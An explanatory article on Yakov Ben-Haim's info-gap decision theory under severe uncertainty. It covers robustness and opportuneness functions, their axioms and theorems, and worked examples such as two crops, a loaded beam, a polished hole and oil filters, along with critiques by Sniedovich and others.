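# Info-gap robust satisficing under severe uncertainty

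## What problem is info-gap theory meant to solve?

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when nobody can supply reliable probabilities and the best available model may be badly wrong. Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Haifa, developed it from the mid-1980s onward, first for engineering problems and later as a general theory of decision. An "info-gap" is the difference between what a decision maker knows and what they need to know to choose responsibly. Under the theory, the decision maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the model and still deliver that outcome.

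Suppose a farmer has to choose between a familiar seed and a new variety. An agronomist forecasts eight tonnes per hectare from the familiar seed and ten from the new one, and the farmer needs six to repay a loan. Both know the forecasts are shaky, and the one for the new variety could be far off because growers have tried it on only a few plots. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice, in which one option looks better but is also much more uncertain, an "innovation dilemma". His examples in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) include genetically engineered seed and immunization programmes whose side effects are unclear. The farmer's numbers are only illustrative, but they show how several sensible-sounding rules can lead to different choices when the model is in doubt.

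### Risk and uncertainty

If the farmer knew the odds of each possible harvest, she would face what the economist Frank Knight called risk. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished risk from "true uncertainty", in which nobody can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He wanted to explain why profit exists when perfect competition ought to remove it. A firm that knows its probabilities can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, like rent, so it earns nothing special for bearing them. Losses without measurable odds do not average out in this way, and Knight argued that profit comes from bearing this uncertainty. Later writers speak of Knightian, deep or severe uncertainty when no probability distribution over the relevant unknowns can be trusted.

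In *Managing innovation dilemmas*, Ben-Haim (2019) adds a second kind of ignorance to Knight's. Besides lacking probabilities, the decision maker doesn't know how wrong the current picture is, so there is no known worst case. Ben-Haim thinks this condition is common, partly because of an argument that goes back to the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. People act on what they know, and they can't know today what they will discover tomorrow. Nobody can therefore fully predict how people will act tomorrow, and a law that fits past behaviour may stop holding.

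A reader of the 2019 piece objected that decision analysts have effective methods for drawing subjective probabilities out of experts, and asked why they should be left out. Ben-Haim replied that anyone who knows the probabilities should use them, but that nobody knows them for inventions that do not yet exist, and often nobody knows them for an adversary's intentions or for how popular preferences will evolve. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the reader was asking about degrees of belief, and an expert can state a degree of belief about almost anything. Ben-Haim's better reply, in the 2012 essay, is that under severe uncertainty the distributions people write down are quite likely wrong, especially about the rare events that the decision maker most wants to avoid or bring about. Part of the case for info-gap theory depends on a harder question, which is whether a bad probability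 is worse than none.

### Rules the farmer could use instead

The simplest rule, which Ben-Haim calls outcome optimization, is to trust the forecasts and choose the option with the best predicted outcome. The farmer would buy the new seed because its forecast yield is ten and the other's is eight. The "economic man" of traditional theory also chooses this way. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes him as having ample knowledge, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best option within his reach. If the model is right, no rule does better. But the farmer distrusts one forecast much more than the other, and the rule doesn't take that into account. She could replace each forecast with a probability distribution and choose the seed with the higher average yield, which helps if the distributions are sound. Ben-Haim counts this as another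 kind of outcome optimization, open to the same errors.

Simon's alternative was satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), described two ways to build a decision model that people can compute with. They can keep optimization and simplify the world until the optimum can be computed, or accept a good-enough decision and keep more of the real world in the model. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, points out that Knight's picture of how business people decide had much in common with satisficing.

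Ben-Haim adopts Simon's goal for a somewhat different reason. Simon stressed the limits of human knowledge and of human and machine computation. Ben-Haim worries that the model may be badly wrong, in which case even unlimited computing power would give a bad answer. Satisficing alone also doesn't tell the farmer which seed to choose, since both forecasts are above six tonnes and either seed seems good enough.

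Maximin does not use the forecasts. The statistician Abraham Wald gave the rule its modern form in 1945, remarking that in most applications one cannot even postulate that a prior probability distribution exists. The decision maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. (When outcomes are measured as losses instead of rewards, the rule is called minimax.) If the farmer can say that the familiar seed never yields less than five tonnes and the new one never less than three, she plants the familiar seed. But she has to know the lowest possible yield of each seed. If she admits that either crop might fail completely, both worst cases are zero and maximin gives her no reason to prefer one seed to the other. Ben-Haim accepts the rule where an analyst can name a meaningful worst case. He objects to it where the analyst can safely rule out only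 what the laws of science forbid, because its advice may then be too cautious to be useful.

### How wrong can the model be?

Ben-Haim keeps Simon's goal of a good-enough outcome and the demand for a guarantee found in worst-case thinking, but he does not require anyone to say in advance how bad things can get.

According to Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, the decision maker has to supply a model of the system, a performance requirement, and an info-gap model of the uncertainty. The system model gives the outcome of each option for any state of the unknowns, and the requirement is the level of performance that counts as good enough. The info-gap model, which is the distinctive part, is a family of nested sets of possible values, usually growing outward from the nominal estimate, the decision maker's best single guess. A number called the horizon of uncertainty indexes the sets, and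 a larger horizon allows larger errors. The sets have no probabilities attached, and there is no largest set except where a definition limits the values (a probability cannot exceed one, for instance).

An option's robustness is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which it meets the requirement for every value in the set. Robust satisficing is Ben-Haim's term for choosing the option with the greatest robustness.

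The farmer and the agronomist might agree that one step outward on this scale means an error of up to half a tonne for the familiar seed and up to two tonnes for the new one. The familiar seed can then absorb four steps of error before the harvest drops below six tonnes, while the new seed can absorb only two, so the farmer plants the familiar seed. Her choice depends heavily on those step sizes. If each step were one tonne for both seeds, the new seed could absorb four steps and the familiar seed only two. The theory does not supply the right scale, so the farmer and the agronomist have to base it on what they know about seeds.

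According to Ben-Haim, people use maximin to find out how bad the worst case is, and info-gap theory to find out how wrong their models can be while the outcome stays acceptable. They can pursue the second question without knowing the maximum error. In his view, the analyst must still judge whether an error of four steps is a lot or a little.

The reader who asked about probabilities also found the approach remarkably risk-averse. If losing $100 would bankrupt a firm, the reader wrote, info-gap analysis seems to eliminate every plan in which the firm could lose $100. Ben-Haim answered that the decision maker controls the trade-off. A more ambitious goal means less robustness, so a very cautious person can choose a modest goal and a bold person an ambitious one. This answers the objection as the reader put it, because the analyst keeps plans that could fail and ranks them by how large an error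 it would take to make them fail. But the ranking doesn't account for how likely an error of that size is, which was the reader's first complaint.

Uncertainty can also lead to better outcomes than expected. For these cases Ben-Haim defines opportuneness, the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which an option could deliver a specified windfall. A smaller value is better, because it means a slight error in the model would be enough to make the windfall possible, though not guaranteed. An option that scores well on robustness may score badly on opportuneness. In practice, satisficing requirements are more common than windfall requirements, according to the Technion.

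### From uncertain loads to a general theory

Engineers were describing uncertainty with sets long before Ben-Haim. Elishakoff, Wang and Qiu (2008) point to Bulgakov, who in the 1940s studied disturbances that stay within a constant bound but may otherwise vary over time in almost any smooth way. He called this the problem of accumulation of disturbances, and it has a considerable literature in Russian. In 1968 Schweppe independently developed a similar idea, using an ellipsoid to bound the uncertain variables. Engineers who use such sets specify which values are possible without claiming which are likely. An info-gap model differs from Bulgakov's in that it leaves the size of the set open instead of fixing the bound.

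Ben-Haim came to the subject through the problem of measuring a small quantity of radioactive material scattered through a block of something else. A detector picks up the radiation, but the block absorbs part of it, so the strength of the signal depends on where the material is as well as how much there is. The material's location is unknown, and choosing a probability distribution over the possible arrangements takes either strong assumptions or extensive data. Ben-Haim looked for ways to place the detectors and interpret their signals without such assumptions or data. According to Technion's *Assay of Material*, his 1985 work on the problem produced an early version of the info-gap model, though not yet under that name.

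The next problems came from mechanics. A hollow cylindrical shell can carry a load along its axis far greater than its own weight, but tiny imperfections in its shape can vastly reduce that strength. These imperfections arise in manufacture or use, and the designer does not know their shape, depth or location. Probabilistic tools for this problem already existed, but according to Technion's *Mechanical Systems*, verifying a probability model of the imperfections took considerable effort. Ben-Haim and Isaac Elishakoff replaced the probability model with a set of possible imperfections and published the approach in a 1990 book, *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics*. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it.) Related studies dealt with vehicle dynamics and crack growth.

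Ben-Haim turned a way of describing uncertainty into a way of choosing between designs by applying it to reliability. Engineers had traditionally measured a machine's reliability as the probability that it accomplishes its mission. In *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences*, a 1996 textbook, Ben-Haim proposed a non-probabilistic measure. The designer works out how wrong the models and data can be before the design fails its specifications, and prefers the design that tolerates more error. Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* motivates this approach by noting that much of the uncertainty in such systems comes from unfamiliar environments, new materials or new uses of existing technology. Probability distributions are hardest to check in these cases. In 1999 Ben-Haim gave info-gap models their own axioms, which are completely different from Kolmogorov's axioms for probability.

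The reliability question applies to more than machines. In *Information Gap Decision Theory*, Ben-Haim (2001) applied it to project management, economics, environmental management and medical decisions, among other fields, and covered standard decision-analysis topics such as gambling and the value of information. Many later researchers cite the second edition, *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2006). The theory had a recognized place in policy analysis by 2019, when Marchau, Walker and colleagues included it in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as one of five approaches to designing strategic plans, with a chapter by Ben-Haim. Engineers continue to extend it. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) adapted it to running electricity networks when renewable generation and demand are uncertain.

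The 2019 chapter also drew a long rebuttal from the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, who first put his objections in writing in 2006. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) argues that the theory is not new, because info-gap robustness reinvents an older measure called the stability radius and the decision rule is a form of maximin. He also argues that searching outward from one estimate cannot cope with severe uncertainty when the estimate may be a wild guess. Another dispute is whether someone who maximizes robustness is still a maximizer. Ben-Haim grants that satisficers and outcome optimizers "both might be optimizing something", but says they differ in what they expect of the outcome.

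## How is info-gap robustness calculated?

To calculate an option's robustness, an analyst finds the horizon of uncertainty at which the worst outcome drops to the level the decision maker requires. The calculation needs a performance function, an info-gap model and a requirement.

The performance function, R(q, u), gives the reward from option q when the unknown quantity has the value u. An option can be a number (how much to plant), a design, or a choice between "go" and "no-go". The unknown can be one number, a list of numbers, a function such as the load at every point along a beam, or a probability distribution that the analyst doesn't trust. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), for example, describes info-gap models made of nested sets of probability densities. The requirement, r, is the smallest acceptable reward. Engineers often start from a quantity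 that should stay small, such as stress or cost, and negate it to get a reward.

### Info-gap models

Write U(h) for the set of values that the unknown could take at horizon h, and ũ for the nominal estimate. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, builds the definition on two axioms:

- Nesting: if h ≤ h′, then U(h) ⊆ U(h′). A larger horizon keeps every value that a smaller one allowed and may add more.
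- Contraction: U(0) = {ũ}. At horizon zero the estimate is the only possible value.

Nobody knows how large the horizon must be for the set to contain the true value.

The simplest common model is the fractional-error model, which measures the error against a scale s:

U(h) = { u : |u − ũ| / s ≤ h }

If s is the size of the estimate, h = 0.2 allows errors of up to 20%. The analyst can also choose a different s, which is covered in a later section. With several unknowns, each has its own scale. When the unknown is a function, the scale can vary from point to point, so an engineer who expects turbulence around the middle of a beam can allow larger errors there. Ben-Haim calls this an envelope-bound model.

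The fractional-error model lets every unknown take its worst value at the same time. An ellipsoid-bound model rules out such extreme combinations:

U(h) = { u : (u − ũ)ᵀ V (u − ũ) ≤ h² }

Here u is a list of numbers and V is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that the analyst chooses. V sets the ellipsoid's shape and h its size. With two unknowns, the sets are ellipses centred on the estimate. If V is diagonal, a larger entry makes the ellipse narrower in that direction, which suits a quantity that tends to vary less. Entries off the diagonal tilt the ellipse, so the analyst can represent two errors that tend to rise and fall together.

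Other models suit other kinds of partial knowledge. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) lists energy-bound, slope-bound and Fourier-bound models, and notes that the axioms leave the choice largely to the analyst. An energy-bound model limits the total squared error over time. It suits a gust of wind, which may briefly be far stronger than expected but can't stay that strong.

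### The robustness function

With these inputs, the robustness of option q is

ĥ(q, r) = max { h : ( min R(q, u) over all u in U(h) ) ≥ r }

The robustness of option q for requirement r is the largest horizon h at which the smallest reward, over every u in U(h), is still at least r. If the option falls short of r even when the estimate is exactly right, no horizon meets this condition, and Ben-Haim sets the robustness to zero. If every horizon meets it, the robustness is infinite.

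In practice, the analyst first finds the worst reward at horizon h, written m(h), then sets m(h) equal to r and solves for h.

Take an invented example. Crop A has a predicted yield of 10 tonnes per hectare and an error scale of 3, and the reward is simply the yield. At horizon h the yield can be anything from 10 − 3h to 10 + 3h, so the worst yield is 10 − 3h. Setting this equal to r gives

ĥ = (10 − r) / 3

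| Requirement r (tonnes per hectare) | Robustness ĥ | Yields possible at that horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 only |
| 7 | 1 | 7 to 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 to 16 |

A robustness of 2 means the forecast can be wrong by twice the error scale, or 6 tonnes, before the yield could fall below the requirement. For requirements above 10 tonnes, the robustness is zero because even the predicted yield is too low.

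The method is the same when the unknown is a whole curve. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, considers a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end. The engineer expects an even load of φ̃ per metre, but the true load may differ from this by up to h at any point. The worst case is a load of φ̃ + h everywhere, which produces a bending moment (the turning force that bends the beam) of (φ̃ + h)L²/8 at the middle. If the beam fails when the bending moment exceeds M, then

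ĥ = 8M/L² − φ̃

A shorter or stronger beam can therefore tolerate a larger error in the load. Knowing more about the load can also increase the robustness. If the expected load is zero, the robustness is 8M/L². If the engineer then learns that the load must follow a sine wave with two half-waves along the beam, one pushing down and the other up, the same method gives 4π²M/L². This is nearly five times as large for the same beam, because the engineer can now rule out the load shapes that bend it most.

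If Q is the set of available options, the robust-satisficing choice is

q̂(r) = the q in Q for which ĥ(q, r) is greatest

When there are several requirements, such as a minimum yield and a maximum cost, Ben-Haim suggests calculating a robustness for each and taking the smallest, because an option fails if it misses any one of them. The choice still depends on r. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) writes that decision makers often settle r and q together, revising them as they see how much robustness each requirement leaves.

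### Stricter requirements and robustness

The figures for crop A show robustness falling as the requirement rises. This is true in general. If r₁ < r₂, then for any option

ĥ(q, r₁) ≥ ĥ(q, r₂)

To prove it, start with nesting. A larger horizon keeps all the old possibilities and may add worse ones, so the worst reward m(h) can fall or stay level as h grows, but it can't rise. The horizons that meet a given requirement therefore run without a gap from zero up to ĥ. Now compare the two requirements. Any horizon with m(h) ≥ r₂ also has m(h) ≥ r₁, because r₁ is lower. Every horizon that passes the stricter test thus passes the easier one, and the largest horizon that passes the easier test must be at least as large. (If no horizon passes the stricter test, its robustness is zero and there is nothing to prove.)

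In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim calls the theorem an immediate consequence of nesting, though the comparison between r₁ and r₂ does not require the sets to be nested. But without nesting, an option could fail at some horizon smaller than ĥ, so ĥ would no longer mark the limit of safe error.

The theorem allows two different requirements to have the same robustness. Suppose a buyer pays the grower of crop A a flat 1,000 euros per hectare if the yield reaches 7 tonnes and nothing otherwise, and the reward is now this payment. A grower who needs 500 euros and a grower who needs 1,000 both need 7 tonnes, so both have a robustness of 1. *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2000) rules out such ties by assuming that the reward changes continuously with the unknown and that the sets expand steadily with h. The worst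 reward at horizon ĥ(q, r) is then exactly r, since if it were higher, the horizon could grow a little more without breaking the requirement. Two different requirements can't both equal the worst reward at one horizon, so the higher requirement has strictly less robustness wherever both robustness values are positive and finite.

Ben-Haim called this a "gambler's theorem" because the decision maker must choose how much security to give up for a larger reward, although the calculation uses no probabilities. The trade-off also holds when the decision maker can switch options. The option that is most robust for r₂ is at least as robust for r₁, and the most robust option for r₁ is at least as robust as that one.

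### Zeroing

Crop A has zero robustness for a requirement of 10 tonnes, the yield its model predicts. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing. In general, ĥ(q, r) = 0 if r = R(q, ũ), provided performance can get worse as soon as any error is allowed.

By contraction, the only possible value at horizon zero is ũ, so the worst reward there is R(q, ũ), which equals r, and horizon zero passes the test. At any horizon above zero, the condition guarantees that some value in the set gives a reward below r, so every such horizon fails. Zero is therefore the largest horizon that passes. Ben-Haim calls a performance function "unsatiated" if its worst value keeps getting strictly worse as the horizon grows. The proof needs only the drop from horizon zero.

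The condition fails for the flat payment. The model predicts a yield of 10 tonnes, for which the grower receives 1,000 euros, but the payment is the same if the yield is 9 or 8 tonnes. The predicted payment has a robustness of 1.

Ben-Haim analyses a more realistic exception, in which an engineer approves a spring if the probability that it fails is at most P. The best available distribution spreads the load evenly between zero and some force F, but heavier loads may occur, and nobody knows how often. The horizon h is the largest total probability that these heavier loads could have. If the spring can withstand forces somewhat above F, the model predicts no failures and the engineer approves it. The approval remains correct until h exceeds P, so if P is 1%, the heavier loads could have a total probability of up to 1% without making the decision wrong. A yes-or-no decision can be robust even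 when the estimates behind it are not, because small errors in the estimates don't always change it.

Where zeroing holds, its practical meaning is debatable. The theorem supports the conclusion that nobody should treat a prediction as a guarantee. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* goes further and argues that model predictions are not a good basis for design or planning decisions, because they have no robustness to errors in the models. But the theorem applies to every option whose performance meets the condition, so it can't favour one of them over another. A crop with a predicted yield of 8 has no robustness for a requirement of 8 or 10. Zero robustness also doesn't mean that a large shortfall is likely, and Ben-Haim grants that the result may be only slightly below the optimum.

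Ben-Haim's main example shows why the distinction matters. A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end, and for a given amount of material the shape with the lowest predicted stress is a straight taper, thickest at the fixed end. If the designer sets the stress limit at the predicted stress, the taper has no robustness to error in the load. But Ben-Haim finds that the taper is the most robust shape for any looser limit, so the designer can keep it and either loosen the limit or add material. By his formulas, the taper needs about 10% more material to stay within the original limit under a load 20% above the estimate. The chapter's general conclusion is that designers should prefer a design with less than the best predicted performance. For the cantilever, this means giving up some performance or spending more on material. In other problems, loosening the requirement does make a different option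 the most robust.

### The cost of robustness

A robustness curve plots ĥ against r. The steeper the curve, the less performance the decision maker must give up to gain more robustness. For crop A the slope is −1/3, so gaining one unit of robustness means lowering the required yield by 3 tonnes. If the error scale were 1, the slope would be −1 and the same gain would mean lowering the required yield by only one tonne.

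The robustness gained by lowering the requirement can also vary along the curve. Ben-Haim considers a manufacturer deciding how much to produce. The selling price is known, but the production cost is uncertain, and the possible error in total cost grows in proportion to the amount produced. With his constants, the robustness of the best production level is 1 + 0.5/r, where r is the required profit and the unit of robustness is a fixed margin between price and cost. Lowering the required profit from 0.2 to 0.1 raises robustness from 3.5 to 6, while lowering it from 1 to 0.9 raises robustness only from 1.5 to about 1.56. A manufacturer who needs only a modest profit can therefore gain much more robustness by requiring slightly less. One who already demands a large profit and accepts low robustness might as well, in Ben-Haim's words, "go to the limit".

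These trade-offs depend on the units of h. If the agronomist halved crop A's error scale, giving up the same 3 tonnes would add two units of robustness instead of one, although the possible error in tonnes would be the same. A slope is most informative when people can translate h into something they understand, such as tonnes of yield or load per metre.

### When robustness and opportuneness conflict

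Opportuneness is the matching calculation for good surprises. If w is a windfall, a reward well above r, then

β̂(q, w) = min { h : ( max R(q, u) over all u in U(h) ) ≥ w }

Opportuneness requires only one value in the set to give an excellent reward, whereas robustness requires every value to give an acceptable one. A smaller β̂ is better. β̂ is zero if the predicted reward already reaches w, and infinite if no horizon makes the windfall possible. Crop A's best yield at horizon h is 10 + 3h, so a windfall of 16 tonnes has an opportuneness of (16 − 10)/3 = 2.

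Crop A also shows what makes the two measures agree or conflict. Suppose an option has predicted reward p, and its reward at horizon h can range from p − sh to p + sh. If p lies between r and w, then

ĥ = (p − r) / s and β̂ = (w − p) / s

A change that raises p without affecting s improves both measures, since ĥ rises and β̂ falls. A change that raises s without affecting p lowers both ĥ and β̂, which worsens robustness but improves opportuneness, because the extra variability makes it easier both to miss the requirement and to reach the windfall.

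Ben-Haim uses an ellipsoid-bound model for the future values of the assets in a portfolio. If all the assets have the same predicted value per unit, every way of dividing a fixed budget has the same predicted total, and only the variability differs. When V is diagonal, the most robust portfolio divides the money in proportion to the diagonal entries, so steadier assets receive more.

In an invented example, an investor divides 100 between two assets, the predicted total is 110, and the diagonal entries of V are 4 and 1. The most robust split is 80 in the first asset and 20 in the second. If the investor needs at least 100 back, this split has a robustness of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for an even split. If the investor hopes for 130, the even split is more opportune because its β̂ is lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.45 for the 80/20 split. Any change to the split that improves one measure worsens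 the other.

The conflict is sharper for the manufacturer. Lowering the required profit from 0.2 to 0.1 raises robustness from 3.5 to 6, but the most robust plan then involves producing much less. That plan leaves almost no chance of a windfall, because by Ben-Haim's formula the error needed to make a profit of 2 possible rises from 19 to 89 in the same units.

For the cantilever, by contrast, Ben-Haim shows that any change in thickness that increases robustness also increases opportuneness. A stiffer shape reduces both the greatest stress under the expected load and the effect of any error in that load.

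Most problems probably fall between these cases. *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024) argues that, for a vibrating beam, robustness and opportuneness improve together across the whole range of designs only if the same design is best for both, which is unusual. If the best designs differ, moving from one towards the other improves one measure and worsens the other. Outside the range between them, moving towards both designs improves both measures. When the two rankings differ, according to Ben-Haim, most decision makers choose by robustness and use opportuneness to fine-tune the choice.

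## Why can the best option change when the requirement changes?

Two options can lose robustness at different rates as the requirement rises, so the most robust choice for a modest goal may not be the most robust choice for an ambitious one. Suppose the grower of crop A could plant crop B instead. B's predicted yield is 8 tonnes per hectare, two fewer than A's, but its error scale is 1 instead of 3. At horizon h its worst yield is 8 − h, so its robustness is

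ĥ = 8 − r

compared with (10 − r)/3 for crop A.

| Requirement r (tonnes per hectare) | Robustness of crop A | Robustness of crop B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0 | A |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 | A |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 6 | 1.33 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3 | B |

The two robustness curves cross at 7 tonnes. A robust satisficer who needs more than that plants crop A, and one who needs less plants crop B. At 10 tonnes or more, neither crop has any robustness, so the grower has to lower her goal or find another crop.

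Ben-Haim calls this change of ranking a preference reversal. He borrowed the term from psychology, where it describes people who choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Those people seem inconsistent, but the grower isn't, because needing 5 tonnes is a different goal from needing 8.

A grower who trusted the forecasts would plant crop A no matter how many tonnes she needed. A robust satisficer would also plant A if the requirement were above 7 tonnes, though for a different reason, and would choose a different crop if it were below 7.

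### The crossing condition

Take two options with predicted rewards p₁ and p₂ and error scales s₁ and s₂, and suppose option 1 has the better prediction. Their worst rewards at horizon h are p₁ − s₁h and p₂ − s₂h. Option 1 starts with a lead of p₁ − p₂, which changes by s₁ − s₂ for each unit of h. The lead reaches zero at

h× = (p₁ − p₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

and the requirement at that point is

r× = p₁ − s₁h×

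For the two crops, h× = 2/2 = 1 and r× = 10 − 3 = 7.

Since p₁ is larger than p₂, the curves cross at a positive robustness h× exactly when s₁ is larger than s₂, meaning that the option with the better prediction also has the larger error scale. If that option's scale is smaller, it is more robust at every requirement it is predicted to exceed. The same is true if the scales are equal, because the curves are then parallel.

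Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves this condition for policies in a linear economic model and finds that the preferred policy can depend on whether the requirement is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a central bank is comparing two policies by their effect on the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain. One policy has a lower predicted gap and a larger error scale. Its lower prediction is an advantage if the bank needs to keep the gap below a ceiling, and the two robustness curves then cross. If the bank instead needs to keep the gap above a floor, this policy is less robust at every floor, because the lower prediction is now a disadvantage too. Two officials who agree about the economy and the uncertainty could therefore favour different policies because one is worried about overheating and the other about a slump.

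The condition also covers some curves that are not straight. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* includes an example of an elastic system that has to move at least a certain distance under a fixed force. The innovative design has a larger predicted displacement than the standard one (6 versus 3), but also a larger error scale for stiffness (1 versus 1/3). The robustness curves bend because displacement is force divided by stiffness, but they still cross only once, at a required displacement of about 2.4. Setting a minimum displacement is equivalent to setting a maximum stiffness, and both curves are straight when plotted against maximum stiffness.

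Other robustness curves can cross more than once. Suppose the seed company promised to make up the difference if crop A yielded less than 3 tonnes. No error could then leave the grower with less than 3 tonnes, so crop A would have infinite robustness for any requirement up to that amount. Crop B would be more robust only for requirements between 3 and 7 tonnes. An analyst who finds one crossing should therefore check the rest of the range of requirements.

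### The innovation dilemma

In an innovation dilemma, the promising option is also less well understood, so its robustness curve is likely to cross that of the familiar option. Ben-Haim traces the dilemma to newness, since people have to decide about an innovation before they understand it as well as they later will. The innovation need not be a technology. In *The Innovation Dilemma*, Ben-Haim (2017) includes Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem among his examples, contrasting this bold diplomatic initiative with the conventional cycle of diplomacy and military action.

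Ben-Haim uses two extreme cases to show how the requirement determines the choice. People should change a situation that is clearly unacceptable, but they have no reason to change one that is fine. The choice depends on what people need and whether the familiar option would reliably provide it, so neither "always try to improve" nor "if it's working, don't fix it" is right in general.

In Ben-Haim's 2017 example of rural poverty, farmers need 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Their traditional methods produce enough with a probability of 0.95, or one shortfall in about 20 years, and the probability distribution behind this figure is well known. A package of new methods has an estimated probability of 0.9967, or one shortfall in about 303 years, but nobody knows much about how often it would lead to very bad harvests.

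Here the requirement is a probability of survival. Because nothing about the traditional methods is in doubt, they have unlimited robustness for any requirement up to 0.95 and no robustness for any higher requirement. The new methods have some robustness for any requirement below 0.9967. Under the rule, a community that would accept 0.95 should therefore keep its traditional methods, and one that needs 0.98 should adopt the new ones.

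The rule is severe at 0.95 because it favours the traditional methods even if the estimate for the new ones could be very wrong and the true probability would still be at least 0.95. A community that might go from a shortfall every 20 years to one every 303 would want to know how wrong the estimate could be, and it can read this from the robustness curve for the new methods. The requirement also doesn't measure the size of a failure. Harvests of 1,100 and 300 kilograms both count as shortfalls, although the second is far worse. If the new methods make total crop failure more likely, a community that is already going hungry may still have something to lose by adopting them.

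### Polishing a drilled hole

When a plate carries a load, stress builds up around any hole in it. The stress concentration factor measures how much higher the stress is at the edge of the hole than far away from it. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim (2016) uses a master's thesis by Or'el Sha'eir to ask whether a designer should have a hole polished after drilling.

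The designer expects drilling to produce a perfect circle, which has a factor of 2.0. But drilling can also leave fine blemishes around the edge, which can raise the stress considerably. Polishing removes the blemishes, but it is slightly off-centre and leaves the hole a little out of round, with a predicted factor of 2.9.

Ben-Haim describes errors in the hole's shape as waves around its edge. He allows waves with up to 100 peaks for the unpolished hole but only up to 20 for the polished one, with a smaller error scale at each wavelength. The unpolished hole is predicted to perform better, but its shape is more uncertain, which makes the choice an innovation dilemma by Ben-Haim's definition.

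Lower stress is better, so a stricter requirement means a lower limit on the factor. The predicted factor is 2.0 for the unpolished hole and 2.9 for the polished one (−2.0 and −2.9 when written as rewards). If the limit is below 2.9, the polished hole fails even if its predicted shape is exactly right. Between 2.9 and about 3.3, both holes have some robustness, but the unpolished one has more. The curves cross at about 3.3, and the polished hole is more robust at any looser limit.

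Polishing gives more robustness only at looser limits because the polished hole's predicted factor uses up most of a strict limit before any error occurs. After that, each further unit of robustness requires less loosening of the limit than it does for the unpolished hole. On Ben-Haim's graph, the polished hole's curve starts at 2.946 and meets the unpolished hole's curve at 3.255. To reach the robustness at that point, the designer has to loosen the limit by about 0.31 from the polished hole's predicted factor, but by about 1.26 from the unpolished hole's, which is roughly four times as much. Polishing therefore makes the plate more robust if the plate can safely carry a factor above 3.3, but less robust if the designer needs to stay below 3.1.

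### When the requirement is negotiable

When two options' robustness curves cross, whoever sets the requirement can strongly influence which option is chosen. An adviser who wants the grower to plant crop A only has to persuade her that she needs 7.5 tonnes rather than 6.5.

The method is easiest to justify when the requirement comes from outside the analysis. Ben-Haim gives the example of a regulator who demands a failure probability below one in a million per year. Competition can also set a requirement. To attract clients, stockbrokers only have to do better than other brokers, though they may advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth. They don't know how well the others will do, so this requirement is itself uncertain. Ben-Haim's weakest example is the owner of a firm who wants it to survive as long as possible but decides on reflection that another 40 years would be enough.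 The owner could just as easily have said 35 or 45. If the best plan changes between those figures, the idea of "good enough" doesn't determine which plan to choose.

Near a crossing, a grower who gets the requirement slightly wrong loses little robustness. At 6.9 tonnes, crop B has a robustness of 1.1 and crop A has 1.03. At 7.1 tonnes, crop A has 0.97 and crop B has 0.9. But the options may differ greatly in other ways. Ben-Haim warns that a slight change in the requirement can switch the preferred economic policy to a much more or much less aggressive one. Opportuneness can break a near-tie. If the grower hopes for 12 tonnes, crop A has an opportuneness of 0.67 and crop B has 4, so she would plant crop A.

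Larger mistakes about the requirement lose more robustness. Suppose the grower can say only that she needs between 6 and 8 tonnes. If she plants crop A and turns out to need 6, she has 0.67 less robustness than crop B would have given her. If she plants crop B and turns out to need 8, she also has 0.67 less than with the other crop, and her robustness is zero. Robust satisficing has no rule for weighing these two mistakes against each other.

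### Presenting a choice that flips

An analyst can turn the crossing into a question the decision maker can answer. Duncan, Aughenbaugh and colleagues (2006) show how in *Considering the Info-Gap Approach to Robust Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, using a choice between two oil filters. One is a cheap steel filter that drivers throw away whole. The other has an aluminium casing that lasts as long as the engine, so drivers replace only the cartridge. The designers estimate that an engine will use 17 filters in its life. On that estimate, the steel design has a lifetime environmental impact of 31.7 millipoints (a standard unit for such scores), and the aluminium design has an impact of 37.6.

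Each extra filter adds much more to the impact of the steel design, so the curves cross at a limit of 39 millipoints, where both designs can tolerate about four filters more than the estimate. With a limit of 40, the aluminium design can tolerate 6.7 extra filters and the steel one 4.5. Duncan and colleagues suggest that the decision maker consider two questions at the crossing: might drivers use more than four extra filters, and is an impact 7.3 millipoints above the best prediction acceptable? If the answer to both is yes, the aluminium design is the better choice. People who know the car market can discuss these questions without knowing info-gap theory.

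The questions are this clear because both designs depend on the same unknown, the number of filters. Duncan and colleagues then treat that number as known and the environmental impact per kilogram of each casing material as uncertain. The estimates are 17.1 millipoints for aluminium and 1.78 for steel, and an error of one millipoint may not be equally plausible for both. Measuring errors as percentages doesn't remove the problem, since it assumes that both estimates tend to be wrong by the same percentage.

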